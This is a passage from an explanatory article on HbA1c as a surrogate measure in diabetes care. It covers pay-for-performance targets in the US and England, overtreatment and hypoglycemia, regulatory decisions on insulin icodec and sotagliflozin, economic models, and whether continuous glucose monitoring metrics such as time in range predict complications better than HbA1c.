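Rivera's correlation of −0.04 for kidney injury doesn't contradict this, because the comparisons were different. The DCCT compared two ways of using the same drug, while Rivera's trials tested many drugs, including some that protect the kidneys in ways other than lowering glucose. In the CREDENCE trial, the SGLT2 inhibitor canagliflozin protected patients' kidneys although their HbA1c was only 0.25 points lower than in the placebo group. Lowering glucose can be good for the kidneys even if the fall in HbA1c doesn't show which drugs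 protect them best.

Trial length also affects the result for retinopathy. Because retinopathy can worsen early in treatment, a regression based on two-year trials such as SUSTAIN-6 could produce a slope with the wrong sign, even if every patient's eyes would eventually benefit.

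## What followed when HbA1c became a target for doctors, payers and regulators?

In 2006, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which grades American health plans, decided to score plans on the share of their diabetes patients with an HbA1c below 7%. Its only earlier measure of glucose control had counted patients above 9%. The new measure joined HEDIS, NCQA's standard set of quality measures, in the 2007 edition, according to CMS's *HEDIS Information Collection Request*. The National Quality Forum's *Diabetes Measure Set Workshop Summary* (2008) notes that payers increasingly used such scores to financially reward or penalize medical groups and individual doctors, and calls the scores "a strong motivator of clinical behavior".

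### The argument over 7%

The expert panel of a national alliance on diabetes quality unanimously rejected the 7% measure before NCQA adopted it. The panel worried about the incentives it would create and suggested 8% as one alternative. Two weeks after the decision, researchers and officials debated it at a conference described by AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality.

Supporters argued that the measure should match the goal in the guidelines. If plans were graded only on how many patients were above 9%, they said, doctors might conclude that 8.9% was good enough. They also said that nobody expected every patient to get below 7%, so doctors had no reason to force treatment on those who could not safely reach that level.

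Opponents replied that the measure would mostly reflect how sick a plan's patients were. They also feared that it would encourage overtreatment, especially of older people, who had less time to benefit. The measure records only whether patients are above or below a threshold, so patients at 7.2% and 8.7% fail equally.

A rough calculation shows how a single cutoff, such as 7%, can direct effort away from the patients who would benefit most. Suppose that 10% of patients with an HbA1c of 7% develop a microvascular complication within ten years, and that each point of HbA1c reduction lowers the risk by 27%, as in the UKPDS. A clinic that lowers HbA1c from 7.3% to 6.9% in 100 patients prevents about one complication, and all 100 patients newly meet the target. Lowering it from 9.5% to 8.0% in 100 patients prevents about eight complications, but none of them meet the target.

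Some evidence also supported the concern about sicker patients. Across one group of American facilities, 48% of all patients had an HbA1c below 7%, compared with only 25% of those on complex drug regimens. When researchers ranked the facilities using only the patients on complex regimens, 8 of the 24 that had ranked significantly high or low no longer did.

### What ACCORD changed in the United States

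After ACCORD, NCQA kept the 7% measure but applied it to fewer people. NCQA's *Proposed Retirement for HEDIS Comprehensive Diabetes Care (CDC)—Medical Attention for Nephropathy* (2020) lists the people excluded, including everyone aged 65 or over and anyone with a previous heart attack, heart failure, dementia, advanced kidney disease, blindness or an amputation. This removed most people like ACCORD's participants from the measure. In December 2009, the National Quality Forum endorsed a second measure, the share of patients with HbA1c below 8%.

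NCQA's case for the restricted measure, in the National Quality Forum's *HbA1c control for a selected population* (2010), cites the extra deaths in ACCORD, which it attributes to an "excessively intensive approach", and the absence of extra deaths in ADVANCE. The form also classifies an HbA1c below 7% as an "outcome", although it is a biomarker by the FDA's definitions. The labelling of HbA1c measures has not been consistent. Anthem's *HEDIS 2022* (2022), a notice from the insurer to doctors, explains that NCQA dropped a measure of whether patients had an HbA1c test because it wanted more "outcome measures". But NCQA's *Glycemic Status Assessment for Patients With Diabetes*, a sample of a new format for the current measure, classifies that measure as a "process" measure.

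The scores depended on record-keeping as well as on glucose. In the 2009 data, the median commercial plan had 31.5% of eligible patients at the goal, but a tenth of plans had 4.2% or fewer and another tenth had 50.1% or more. Glucose control is unlikely to differ that much between large groups of insured Americans. NCQA counts a patient with no recorded result as a failure, so missing laboratory data probably explain many of the lowest scores. Missed tests may also explain a temporary drop in the first year of the pandemic. In NCQA's figures for one type of commercial plan, the share of patients with HbA1c below 8% fell from 58.9% in 2019 to 53.2% in 2020, then recovered to 59.2% in 2021.

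NCQA retired the 7% measure in 2020. Its current measure counts patients below 8% and patients above 9%, and since 2024 it has also accepted an estimate from a continuous glucose sensor, as Premera's *Hemoglobin A1c Control vs. Glycemic Status Assessment* (2025) explains. The Oregon Health Authority's draft specification, *Glycemic Status Assessment for Patients With Diabetes* (2025), adopts this measure for the state's 2026 incentive program.

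### Payment by points in England

British general practices have earned part of their income through the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) since 2004. A practice collects points for meeting targets and is paid for each point. The strictest HbA1c threshold was 7.4% at first, then 7.5%, and in 2009 it fell to 7%, a year after the ACCORD trial stopped its intensive treatment.

The threshold went back up to 7.5% in 2011. *Will changes to QOF affect diabetes care?*, which Brown wrote for primary care teams, attributes the change to ACCORD and to an observational study in which patients with an HbA1c of about 7.5% had the lowest death rate. Brown called the change a retrograde step. Practices like hers had brought half of their patients to 7% by concentrating on younger people and those diagnosed recently, and had added drugs one at a time. ACCORD, by contrast, had tested a target below 6% in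 patients with long-standing disease. Brown wanted to keep 7% for patients early in the disease and use 7.5% for older people and those with longer-standing diabetes.

In April 2019, England began to vary the threshold by patients' frailty rather than by how long they had been diabetic. NICE, the institute that advises the English health service on treatment, describes the change in *Diabetes*. The table shows the main changes in both countries.

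| Year | American health plans (HEDIS) | General practices in England (QOF) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | share above 9% | strictest threshold 7.4% |
| 2007 | share below 7% added | 7.5% |
| 2009 | below 7% limited to younger, healthier patients; below 8% added | 7% |
| 2011 | no change | 7.5% |
| 2019 | no change | 7.5%, or 9% for patients with moderate or severe frailty |
| 2020 | below 7% retired | no change |
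| 2026 | below 8% and above 9% | 7.5%, or 9% for patients with moderate or severe frailty |

NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) offers 17 points for patients without moderate or severe frailty whose HbA1c is 58 mmol/mol or less (7.5% in the older unit). A practice earns nothing if 35% of these patients meet the threshold and the full 17 points if 75% do. In between, the payment rises in a straight line:

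points = 17 × (percentage of patients − 35) ÷ 40

An average practice with 10,000 patients has 542 people in this group, according to NICE. The practice earns one point for about every 13 more patients who reach an HbA1c of 7.5%. Once 75% have reached it, the practice earns no more points for treating the other 135 or so patients more intensively. The calculation leaves out patients who are on the most treatment they can tolerate. In ACCORD, a patient whose HbA1c stayed at 7.5% kept qualifying for more drugs. The exclusion removes the financial reason for practices to keep adding drugs in this way.

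For patients with moderate or severe frailty, a practice can earn 10 points for an HbA1c of 75 mmol/mol (9.0%) or less. NHS England chose that level to prevent the symptoms of high glucose, and advises doctors to set individual targets below it. But neither indicator has a lower limit for HbA1c. A frail patient on insulin with an HbA1c of 5.8% meets the target, and no diabetes indicator in the framework counts episodes of severe hypoglycemia.

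### Did doctors respond to the incentives?

Campbell and colleagues (2009) followed 42 English practices and found that diabetes care was already improving before the QOF began. It improved faster between 2003 and 2005, as the payments came in, but the improvement had slowed by 2007. Practices may have worked toward the thresholds and then had less reason to go further, or the easy gains may have run out. The study had no comparison group without payments.

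English patients who meet the QOF threshold for HbA1c go longer before an unplanned hospital admission. This isn't good evidence that the payments prevent admissions, because patients who reach a threshold are often healthier and keep more appointments.

American data show little reduction in HbA1c after the 7% measure began. In a 2017 study of about 1.7 million insured adults with type 2 diabetes, Lipska and colleagues found that the share below 7% fell from 56.4% to 54.2% between 2006 and 2013, while the share at 9% or above rose from 9.9% to 12.2%. During those years the measure encouraged doctors to lower HbA1c and the news from ACCORD discouraged intensive lowering, so the data can't isolate the effect of either. Doctors' drug choices changed much more than HbA1c did. The share of patients taking rosiglitazone or a related drug fell from 28.5% to 5.6%. Severe hypoglycemia stayed at 1.3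 episodes per 100 patients a year.

### Overtreatment

A low HbA1c is dangerous mainly when it results from drugs that can cause hypoglycemia. In 2015, Lipska and colleagues used American survey data from 2001 to 2010 to estimate how common this was among people with diabetes aged 65 or over. Of the 1,288 older adults with diabetes in the data, 61.5% had an HbA1c below 7%, and 54.9% of those took insulin or a sulfonylurea, which amounts to about a third of all older people with diabetes.

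Doctors seemed to take little account of how healthy their patients were. HbA1c was below 7% in 62.8% of the healthiest patients and 56.4% of the sickest. Among patients below 7%, 60.0% of the sickest took insulin or a sulfonylurea, compared with 50.8% of the healthiest. Some of the sickest patients may have had falsely low results, since anemia and kidney disease can distort the test. But that would not make their treatment appropriate, because a doctor who relied on the result would have underestimated their blood glucose.

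Doctors also usually didn't reduce treatment when HbA1c was very low. Sussman and colleagues (2015) studied veterans over 70 who were taking glucose-lowering drugs. Doctors cut back treatment in 27.0% of the 12,917 patients whose HbA1c was below 6.0%, 20.9% of those between 6.0% and 6.4%, and 17.5% of those whose HbA1c wasn't low.

Hospital admissions are more direct evidence of the harm. Lipska and colleagues reported in 2014 that, among Americans aged 65 or over on Medicare, the public insurance program, admissions for high glucose fell from 114 to 70 per 100,000 person-years between 1999 and 2011. Over the same period, admissions for hypoglycemia (low glucose) rose from 94 to 105, so by 2011 they were 50% higher than admissions for high glucose.

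Admissions for hypoglycemia rose because more people had diabetes. Among people with diabetes, the rate of admission fell by 9.5% for hypoglycemia and by 55.2% for high glucose. These figures leave out the slow damage that treatment is meant to prevent, such as kidney failure, so they can't show whether treatment did more harm than good. They do show that doctors had become much better at preventing crises of high glucose than crises of low glucose, and the American and English quality measures rewarded them only for preventing high glucose.

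### The idolatry of the surrogate

Yudkin, Lipska and Montori (2011) argued in *The idolatry of the surrogate* that medicine had begun to treat HbA1c and similar markers as diseases in their own right. In their account, companies run trials on surrogates because these change quickly. Committees turn the results into guidelines, and payers turn the guidelines into targets. Doctors then reach the targets with drugs that regulators approved for their effect on the same surrogates. Patients who feel well take more drugs, often with little say in the decision, and the harms become clear only years later. They spread the blame beyond the drug industry, because doctors, scientists, professional societies and public health advocates also had an interest in the targets.

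In ACCORD, intensive control reduced the progression of retinopathy by 33% but moderate vision loss by only 12%, and it reduced early albumin leakage by 21% but kidney failure by only 5%. In the four large trials together, each percentage-point reduction in HbA1c was associated with 6% less blindness or severe vision loss (confidence interval 20% less to 10% more). A doctor who judged the benefit to vision from retinal photographs would therefore greatly overestimate it.

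They also described ROADMAP, a trial in which the surrogate improved but survival seemed to worsen. The blood pressure drug olmesartan reduced the share of patients with diabetes who developed albumin in the urine from 9.8% to 8.2%, or 16 fewer per 1,000, but patients on olmesartan had 5.4 more deaths per 1,000. Early albumin in the urine roughly doubles cardiovascular risk, so avoiding it in 16 people would be unlikely to prevent that many deaths.

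Yudkin and colleagues wanted to keep using surrogates, but they proposed treating patients according to their overall risk, testing new drugs against patient outcomes during development, and changing the formulas used to pay doctors. They suggested longer patents as a possible way to compensate companies for the outcome testing.

Defenders of HbA1c targets accept many of these facts but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. The American Diabetes Association continued to encourage good glucose control when ACCORD's intensive treatment stopped. Brown also defended the 7% threshold on the basis of the lasting benefits shown in the UKPDS for newly diagnosed patients.

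Another objection to the figures on blindness and kidney failure is that both usually take much longer to develop than the four or so years those trials covered. The follow-up of ADVANCE, published three years after the article, found less kidney failure in the intensive group, though the absolute benefit was small. Early albumin leakage had been a better guide to kidney failure than Yudkin and colleagues feared.

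The critics have the stronger case about payment. A doctor can discuss a 7% goal with a patient and drop it when treatment becomes a burden, but a payer sees only whether the patient's HbA1c is below 7%. One can therefore support lowering HbA1c and still think it was a mistake to pay doctors for having patients below 7%. NCQA's decision to retire the measure is consistent with that view.

### Current guideline targets

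American and British guidelines still set targets for HbA1c, but they now make more exceptions.

| Guideline | Most adults with type 2 diabetes | Older, frail or seriously ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| American Diabetes Association (2025) | below 7% | below 7.0 to 7.5% if healthy, below 8% with several illnesses, no reliance on HbA1c in very poor health |
| American College of Physicians (2018) | 7 to 8% | no target if life expectancy is under ten years; treat symptoms |
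| NICE | 6.5%, or 7% on a drug that can cause hypoglycemia | a looser target agreed with the patient |

The American College of Physicians also advises doctors to consider reducing treatment when HbA1c falls below 6.5%. The American Diabetes Association objected that the college had given too little weight to the long-term benefits of early control and to newer drugs that seldom cause hypoglycemia. The college relied mainly on trials such as ACCORD and ADVANCE, in which intensive control had not reduced deaths. The disagreement is largely about which patients to have in mind. A 45-year-old on metformin has decades to benefit from avoiding eye and kidney damage and faces little risk from an HbA1c of 6.5%, while an 80-year-old on insulin has less time to benefit and a greater risk of hypoglycemia.

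NICE's two-part target comes closest to dealing with this, because it depends on how the patient reached their HbA1c level. Some local advice goes further. Nottinghamshire APC's *A guide to personalising glucose management in older type 2 diabetic patients* suggests 58 to 64 mmol/mol (7.5 to 8.0%) for moderate frailty. It warns that a result below 53 (7.0%) can be a sign of overtreatment and that infections, admissions and deaths become more likely above 70 (8.6%). The guide therefore gives frail patients a range to stay within, which neither QOF indicator does.

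Guidelines have also stopped basing some drug choices on HbA1c. The American Diabetes Association recommends SGLT2 inhibitors for people with type 2 diabetes and heart failure, and SGLT2 inhibitors or GLP-1 drugs for many with heart or kidney disease, whatever their HbA1c. In 2024, the American College of Physicians recommended adding a drug from one of these classes when metformin isn't enough. It recommended against adding a DPP-4 inhibitor to reduce illness and deaths, even though DPP-4 inhibitors lower HbA1c.

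Payment rules have started to reward treatments that trials have tested against heart attacks or deaths, so they depend less on a surrogate. For 2026/27, NHS England added 12 points for treating one form of heart failure with four kinds of drug, including an SGLT2 inhibitor, regardless of the patient's HbA1c. It also raised the points for prescribing statins to people with diabetes from 6 to 16. Such indicators can still lead doctors to prescribe the drugs to patients who are unlikely to benefit.

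### Why regulators still accept HbA1c

The FDA's draft guidance on efficacy endpoints for diabetes drugs, published in 2023, keeps the change in HbA1c as a basis for approval. The European Medicines Agency's guideline uses it as the main measure of whether a drug controls glucose. Both agencies rely on evidence that lowering HbA1c reduces microvascular complications. Waiting for trials that measure the complications themselves would delay useful drugs by years.

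When regulators decide whether to approve a drug based on HbA1c, they weigh the fall in HbA1c against the harms seen in trials. The FDA has added separate requirements for safety data since 2008. The 2023 draft also describes how a company could show that its drug causes less hypoglycemia. In two applications for type 1 diabetes, the HbA1c and safety results conflicted.

Insulin icodec is a long-acting insulin that patients inject once a week. In ONWARDS 6, a trial of 582 adults with type 1 diabetes, it lowered HbA1c about as much as the daily insulin degludec after 26 weeks, with a difference of 0.05 percentage points. But patients on icodec averaged 19.9 episodes a year of glucose below 54 mg/dL or severe hypoglycemia, compared with 10.4 on degludec. A regulator who looked only at HbA1c would have missed this difference.

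Regulators had to weigh those episodes against the benefit of about 313 fewer injections a year. In 2024, the FDA's advisers voted 7 to 4 that the benefit did not justify the risk in type 1 diabetes. The agency declined to approve the drug that July, citing both its use in type 1 and questions about manufacturing. The European Union approved it the same year for adults with either type of diabetes, but advised using it in type 1 only if a patient would clearly benefit from weekly injections. The two regulators had much the same evidence but gave different weight to hypoglycemia and convenience, and they couldn't use HbA1c to decide how much weight each deserved.

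In the inTandem3 trial, 1,402 people with type 1 diabetes added either sotagliflozin, a tablet related to the SGLT2 inhibitors, or a placebo to their insulin. After 24 weeks, HbA1c was 0.46 percentage points lower with sotagliflozin, but 3.0% of that group had developed diabetic ketoacidosis, compared with 0.6% on placebo. That is roughly 5 extra cases for every 100 patients treated for a year. In ketoacidosis, a body short of insulin breaks down fat so fast that acids build up in the blood, which can be fatal. Drugs of this type can also cause it when glucose is nearly normal, so patients may not recognize it.

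To capture both benefit and harm, the trial's primary endpoint counted patients who had an HbA1c below 7% and had avoided both severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis. Sotagliflozin appeared very effective by this measure, with 28.6% of patients succeeding against 15.2% on placebo. But a patient in intensive care with ketoacidosis and a healthy patient with an HbA1c of 7.1% both count as failures. Because the endpoint weights them equally, a small benefit to many patients can easily outweigh a serious harm to a few.

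The FDA's advisers split 8 to 8 on sotagliflozin for type 1 diabetes in 2019, and the agency rejected the application. European regulators approved the drug that year for overweight patients with type 1 diabetes, though the approval later ended at the company's request. The company applied again in the United States for people with both type 1 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 2024 the advisers voted 11 to 3 against the drug, and the FDA again declined to approve it.

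### HbA1c in economic models

A health service deciding whether to pay for a drug has to value its lifetime benefits, usually from trials that lasted less than a year. In England, companies send NICE a computer model that predicts complications, deaths and costs from changes in HbA1c, weight and other measurements. The model converts the complications and deaths into quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. *A Review of Economic Models Submitted to NICE's Technology Appraisal Programme* (Daly, Elvidge and colleagues, 2022) examined the eight appraisals of diabetes treatments that used such models. Seven were for SGLT2 inhibitors and related drugs, and one was for insulin pumps.

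HbA1c was one of the inputs that most affected the modelled results. NICE's independent reviewers doubted that it could reliably predict heart attacks and strokes in type 2 diabetes, and nobody knew how long the fall in HbA1c would last after the trials ended. The equations that link HbA1c to complications come mostly from the UKPDS, which excluded people over 65 and some with heart disease. UKPDS patients whose HbA1c rose also received more treatment, so the equations already include some of that treatment's effect, and a model that adds the effect of later treatment separately counts that part twice.

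Predictions for type 1 diabetes were worse. One widely used model, CORE, predicted that 68.8% of patients would be alive after 25 years, but 81.0% were alive in the study used to check it, so the model predicted about 64% more deaths than occurred. An error this large could make a drug look much more or less valuable than it is, depending on which deaths the model predicts the drug will prevent.

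It is hard to include a drug's other effects in a model built around HbA1c. HbA1c predicts heart failure poorly, so such a model can miss much of the benefit of SGLT2 inhibitors for patients with type 2 diabetes. It can also miss harms. Daly and colleagues found that models for type 1 diabetes left out deaths from ketoacidosis or captured them poorly because there was too little data. NICE used models of this kind in 2020 to appraise sotagliflozin for type 1 diabetes. Such a model can count decades of fewer complications from a lower HbA1c while giving too little weight to ketoacidosis, the harm that led the FDA to reject the drug.

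## Are continuous glucose measures closer to what patients care about?

Continuous glucose monitoring (CGM) can reveal hypoglycemia that an HbA1c test misses. A small sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells every 1, 5 or 15 minutes, depending on the model. The FDA's *Submitting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data in Clinical Trials* (2026) gives 288 as the expected number of daily readings from a sensor that takes one every five minutes.

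The best-known summary of these readings is time in range, the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Others are the time below 70 or 54 mg/dL, the time above 180 or 250 mg/dL, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the readings divided by their average. A newer measure, time in tight range, is the share between 70 and 140 mg/dL, a range closer to the levels of people without diabetes.

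### Same HbA1c, same time in range

Time in range separates the two patients in the first section who shared an HbA1c of 7.0%, because Patient A spent the whole day in range and Patient B only 38% of it. But two patients can share both an HbA1c and a time in range. Suppose Patients C and D each spend ten hours a day at 130 mg/dL and ten at 160. Patient C spends the other four hours at 199, while Patient D spends three of them at 248 and one at 52. Both average 154 mg/dL, so the standard formula gives both an HbA1c of 7.0%.

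The table compares them with the usual targets for adults. An international consensus proposed the main targets in 2019, according to *Time in Range as a Marker of Concurrent Glycemic and Lipid Improvement*. The targets for high glucose come from a Japanese document, *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices*.

| Measure | Target | Patient C | Patient D |
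|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range (70 to 180 mg/dL) | above 70% | 83% | 83% |
| Time in tight range (70 to 140) | none in the 2019 consensus | 42% | 42% |
| Time below 70 | below 4% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Time below 54 | below 1% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Time above 180 | below 25% | 17% | 13% |
| Time above 250 | below 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Coefficient of variation | below 36% | 16% | 27% |

Patient D misses only the two targets for low glucose and spends less time above 180 mg/dL than Patient C. Time in range can't distinguish them because all time outside the range counts the same. Raising Patient D's hour at 52 mg/dL to 110 would add four percentage points to time in range, but so would lowering an hour at 185 to 175.

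Patient D would probably notice the hour at 52 mg/dL, since the FDA puts the usual onset of symptoms at about 54. During the day, they would have to stop and eat and could not safely drive, but at night they might sleep through it. Some people with diabetes no longer feel their lows at all, which makes the lows more dangerous. Three hours at 248 might cause thirst or tiredness, but neither patient would notice the difference between 130 and 160, or a rise from 179 to 181.

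*Increased Derived Time in Range Is Associated with Reduced Risk* notes that doctors may accept a lower time in range for older patients and others at high risk of severe hypoglycemia, and put avoiding lows first.

Time in tight range is useful mainly for people who are already in the wider range most of the day. Patient A, for example, spent 100% of the time in range but only 33% in tight range. A high target for time in tight range would push average glucose toward normal, as ACCORD's target did, so its safety would depend on how well the treatment avoided low glucose.

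*Time in range and diabetes complications* (Beck, 2020) cites surveys in which patients called time in range an important outcome. Patients may value it because they expect fewer episodes of low glucose now or fewer complications later, and researchers have to test both expectations.

### Evidence from a trial without sensors

The best-known evidence comes from the DCCT, which ended years before glucose sensors went on sale. *Validation of Time in Range as an Outcome Measure* (Beck, Bergenstal and colleagues, 2018) therefore used the trial's fingerstick readings. On one day every three months, participants had taken seven samples, one before each meal, one 90 minutes after each meal, and one at bedtime. The share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL averaged 41% across 1,440 participants.

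For each 10 percentage points less time in range, patients had a 64% higher rate of new or worsening retinopathy (95% confidence interval 51 to 78%) and a 40% higher rate of early albumin leakage into the urine (25 to 56%). These associations come from comparing different patients, and the researchers considered them strong enough to make time in range an acceptable endpoint for trials.

The measurements were crude, with only seven readings a day and none overnight, so a single reading changes time in range by 14 percentage points. Over six and a half years, each participant supplied about 180 readings, fewer than a modern sensor can collect in a day. Such errors usually weaken an association, so the true association may be stronger. However, average glucose from the same fingersticks gave similar results, so the analysis doesn't show that time in range adds information beyond average glucose.

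Kovatchev and colleagues later used machine learning to simulate the sensor readings that each DCCT participant might have had. HealthDay's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Can Predict Microvascular Complications in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that simulated time in range was above 60% with intensive treatment and below 40% with conventional treatment, and that it predicted retinopathy and albumin leakage about as well as HbA1c did. But a simulation can't recover an individual participant's overnight glucose low if nobody measured it.

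The DCCT provides some evidence about treatment, because its intensive regimen raised time in range and prevented complications. The regimen also lowered HbA1c, so the trial supports both measures and can't show which is better. But severe hypoglycemia was about three times as common with intensive treatment, so the group with more time in range also had more of the harm that patients notice most.

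In DEVOTE, a trial of two insulins in type 2 diabetes, patients with a higher time in range had severe hypoglycemia less often and had fewer major cardiovascular and microvascular events. In the DCCT, which compared treatments, lowering glucose with the insulin of the 1980s caused more hypoglycemia. The two findings are compatible because the DEVOTE analysis compared patients with one another, and people whose diabetes is easy to control tend to have both more time in range and fewer lows.

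### Evidence from sensors

Studies that used CGM are more recent and mostly cover type 2 diabetes. *Time in Range and Adverse Outcomes in Type 2 Diabetes* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 24 observational studies with a total of 35,916 participants. Most of the studies used sensors, typically for three days, and three used fingersticks. The table shows the odds ratio for each outcome when time in range is 10 percentage points higher.

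| Outcome | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.93) |
| Nerve damage in the limbs | 0.77 (0.71 to 0.84) |
| Narrowed arteries in the legs | 0.86 (0.82 to 0.91) |
| Any retinopathy | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.95) |
| Retinopathy that threatens sight | 0.93 (0.87 to 0.98) |
| Large amounts of albumin in the urine | 0.58 (0.27 to 1.21) |
| Amputation | 0.95 (0.88 to 1.03) |

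The albumin result became clearer without the fingerstick data, with an odds ratio of 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90).

Twenty of the 24 studies were cross-sectional, meaning they recorded glucose and complications at the same time, so they can't show which came first. For example, nerve damage can slow stomach emptying, which makes glucose after meals harder to control and could reduce time in range.

The result for deaths comes from three studies. Qu and colleagues rate the evidence as high certainty, partly because they treat an odds ratio of 0.9 or less as a large effect. That threshold is generous, since an effect normally counts as large in the rating system they used only if the risk is at least halved. Whether the result meets their threshold also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. The odds ratio is 0.88 per 10 points of time in range, but it would be 0.94 (the square root of 0.88) per 5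 points and would no longer count as large.

The gradient for time in range is similar to the one for HbA1c. A time in range of 70% corresponds to an HbA1c of about 7%, and 50% to about 8%, so a difference of 10 points in time in range corresponds to roughly half a point of HbA1c. The UKPDS gradient would predict 7% fewer deaths for an HbA1c half a point lower (1 − 0.86^0.5), compared with 12% lower odds in the sensor studies for 10 more points of time in range. In ACCORD, the HbA1c gradient failed to predict the effect of intensive treatment on survival, and nobody has yet tested the time-in-range gradient in a comparable way.

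Another 2026 analysis, *Serum 1,5‐Anhydroglucitol Identifies Residual Mortality Risk Beyond Time in Range*, followed 3,677 people with type 2 diabetes for a median of 7.4 years, and 522 of them died. Low time in range at the start predicted death. But even among patients who met the 70% target, those with low blood levels of 1,5-anhydroglucitol, a substance the kidneys excrete when glucose is high, died at 1.69 times the rate of the others (1.25 to 2.28). Other illnesses may explain some of this difference.

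There is less evidence on cardiovascular deaths. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Derived Metrics and Cardiovascular Risk Among People With Diabetes* cites two longitudinal studies that linked these deaths to time in range or to hypoglycemia.

Randomized trials of sensors have mostly been too small to measure effects on deaths or complications. *Potential Benefits of Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Predicting Vascular Outcomes* describes a British trial of 141 people with type 2 diabetes who had recently had a heart attack. Those given sensors had less hypoglycemia and slightly more time in range than those who used fingersticks. Because patients were assigned at random, these differences were effects of the monitoring. The researchers also recorded deaths and major cardiovascular events, but treated them as exploratory because the trial was small.

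### Does time in range predict better than HbA1c?

The main reply to Beck's group, *Association of Estimated Time-in-Range Capillary Glucose Levels Versus HbA1c* (Lachin, Bebu and colleagues, 2022), used the same DCCT fingerstick data and adjusted for each patient's HbA1c and other characteristics. After adjustment, a 10-point lower time in range was associated with only a 12% higher rate of retinopathy (0 to 26%), compared with 64% in Beck's analysis. HbA1c remained a clear predictor in five of six adjusted analyses, where each half-point increase was associated with at least a 19% higher rate of complications. Lachin and colleagues conclude that HbA1c explains most of time in range's association with complications and should remain the preferred outcome in studies of type 1 complications.

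This refutes the claim that the DCCT showed time in range to be the better predictor. It is a less fair test of CGM, because it compares a laboratory test that reflects two to three months of glucose with seven fingersticks from a single day. When a model includes two closely related measures, the noisier one usually comes out as the weaker predictor.

Sensor studies tend to favor time in range. In 20 of the 24 studies that Qu and colleagues reviewed, time in range remained significantly associated with complications or death after adjustment for HbA1c. *Can continuous glucose monitoring-derived glycemic variability predict retinal neurodegeneration earlier than HbA1c* reports that in a cross-sectional study of 808 people with type 1 diabetes, some associations for both time in range and time in tight range also remained significant after this adjustment.

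Such results don't prove that time in range adds information beyond average glucose, although Qu and colleagues take them as proof. People with the same HbA1c can have quite different average glucose. Those with a higher average would have less time in range and probably more complications, even if swings in glucose did no harm. Time in range could then predict complications better than HbA1c simply because the sensor measures the average more accurately.

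Stimson, Crane and colleagues (2025), in *CGM‐derived average glucose is more strongly associated with microvascular complications than HbA1c*, compared 9,023 pairs of HbA1c results and 14-day sensor records from 2,721 adults with type 1 diabetes. The sensor average had the stronger association with complications. Because the complications were already present, the study doesn't show that the sensor average predicts them better, but it suggests that much of the advantage of CGM may come from a better average.

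The evidence on variability is mixed. In a 2022 review, *Complications of Diabetes and Metrics of Glycemic Management*, the association between the standard deviation of glucose and complications remained significant after adjustment for HbA1c in seven papers and lost significance in three. A fair test of variability or time in range would adjust for average glucose from the same sensor. Until researchers do this in large studies that follow patients over time, there is little reason to think time in range predicts complications better than a sensor's average.

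### Pumps, drugs and regulators

Time in range has become a standard primary endpoint in trials of automated insulin delivery, in which software adjusts a pump's insulin delivery based on sensor readings. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis of trials of one such system, used time between 70 and 180 mg/dL and time between 70 and 140 mg/dL as its two primary outcomes, with severe hypoglycemia and diabetic ketoacidosis as secondary outcomes.

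Trials can be much smaller if they measure time in range instead of retinopathy. If time in range varies between patients with a standard deviation of 16 points, as in the DCCT, a trial needs only about 40 patients per group to detect a 10-point difference (2 × 7.84 × (16 ÷ 10)²). Even if the treatment changed retinopathy as much as Beck's gradient predicts, a trial would need about 130 patients whose eyes got worse to detect the effect (4 × 7.84 ÷ (ln 1.64)²), or roughly 6,400 patient-years if 2% of patients got worse each year.

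Time in range is also easier to defend as a proxy in trials of pumps than in trials of new drugs. Patients in both groups of a pump trial usually take insulin, as they did in the DCCT, so a drug effect unrelated to glucose is less likely to change the relationship between glucose and complications. Trials still need to count severe episodes separately, because a two-hour low that ends in a seizure is only 0.09% of three months, too little to noticeably change a patient's time in range.

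In its 2023 draft guidance on diabetes drugs, the FDA doesn't accept time in range as a primary endpoint, calling it a biomarker that "has not been established as a surrogate for a clinical outcome". Companies may report time in range on a drug's label if the drug has already been shown to improve HbA1c or reduce hypoglycemia.

The FDA classifies severe hypoglycemia as a clinical outcome because it directly affects how patients feel and function. It considers glucose below 54 mg/dL an acceptable surrogate for harms such as confusion and poor coordination. The FDA prefers that companies claiming a reduction in hypoglycemia show fewer severe episodes. Where these are very rare, it may accept a combined count that also includes episodes below 54 mg/dL.

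The company must also show that its drug didn't avoid lows by letting glucose run higher. HbA1c may be at most 0.1 points worse than in the comparison group, and the confidence interval must exclude a difference of 0.3 points. Patient D could reduce lows by taking less insulin, and this rule prevents a company from presenting the same trade-off as an improvement.

In its May 2026 technical specifications, the FDA still called the 2023 guidance a draft, and the guidance is labeled "Not for implementation". The specifications explain how companies should submit sensor data, including reasons for missing readings, but they don't set standard definitions of endpoints. Each company must define and justify its own, including how long glucose has to stay low to count as an episode. Two trials could therefore report different numbers of episodes from identical readings. The specifications don't cover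 automated insulin delivery.

European rules are similar but give time in range slightly more weight. EMA's *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products in the treatment or prevention* (2023), in force since January 2024, keeps HbA1c as the primary endpoint and lists time in range as a secondary endpoint. A company whose new insulin flattens the peaks after meals must also show a relevant improvement in HbA1c, time in range, hypoglycemia or another clinically important outcome before it can claim the insulin is superior. The guideline doesn't cover pumps.

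The European Medicines Agency also recommends asking patients about satisfaction, treatment burden and daily life, partly to put sensor results in context. The Digital Medicine Society supports combining patients' reports with sensor data, but cautions that the reports need more validation and that sensors have technical limitations at low glucose.

### Harm while glucose is in range

An important advantage of CGM over HbA1c is that it can detect lows that an average hides. Time in range has been tested less than HbA1c as a surrogate for complications, and most of the evidence for it comes from associations across patients. A doctor adjusting insulin can reasonably use both measures, with a separate limit on time below 54 mg/dL so that fewer highs can't make up for dangerous lows.

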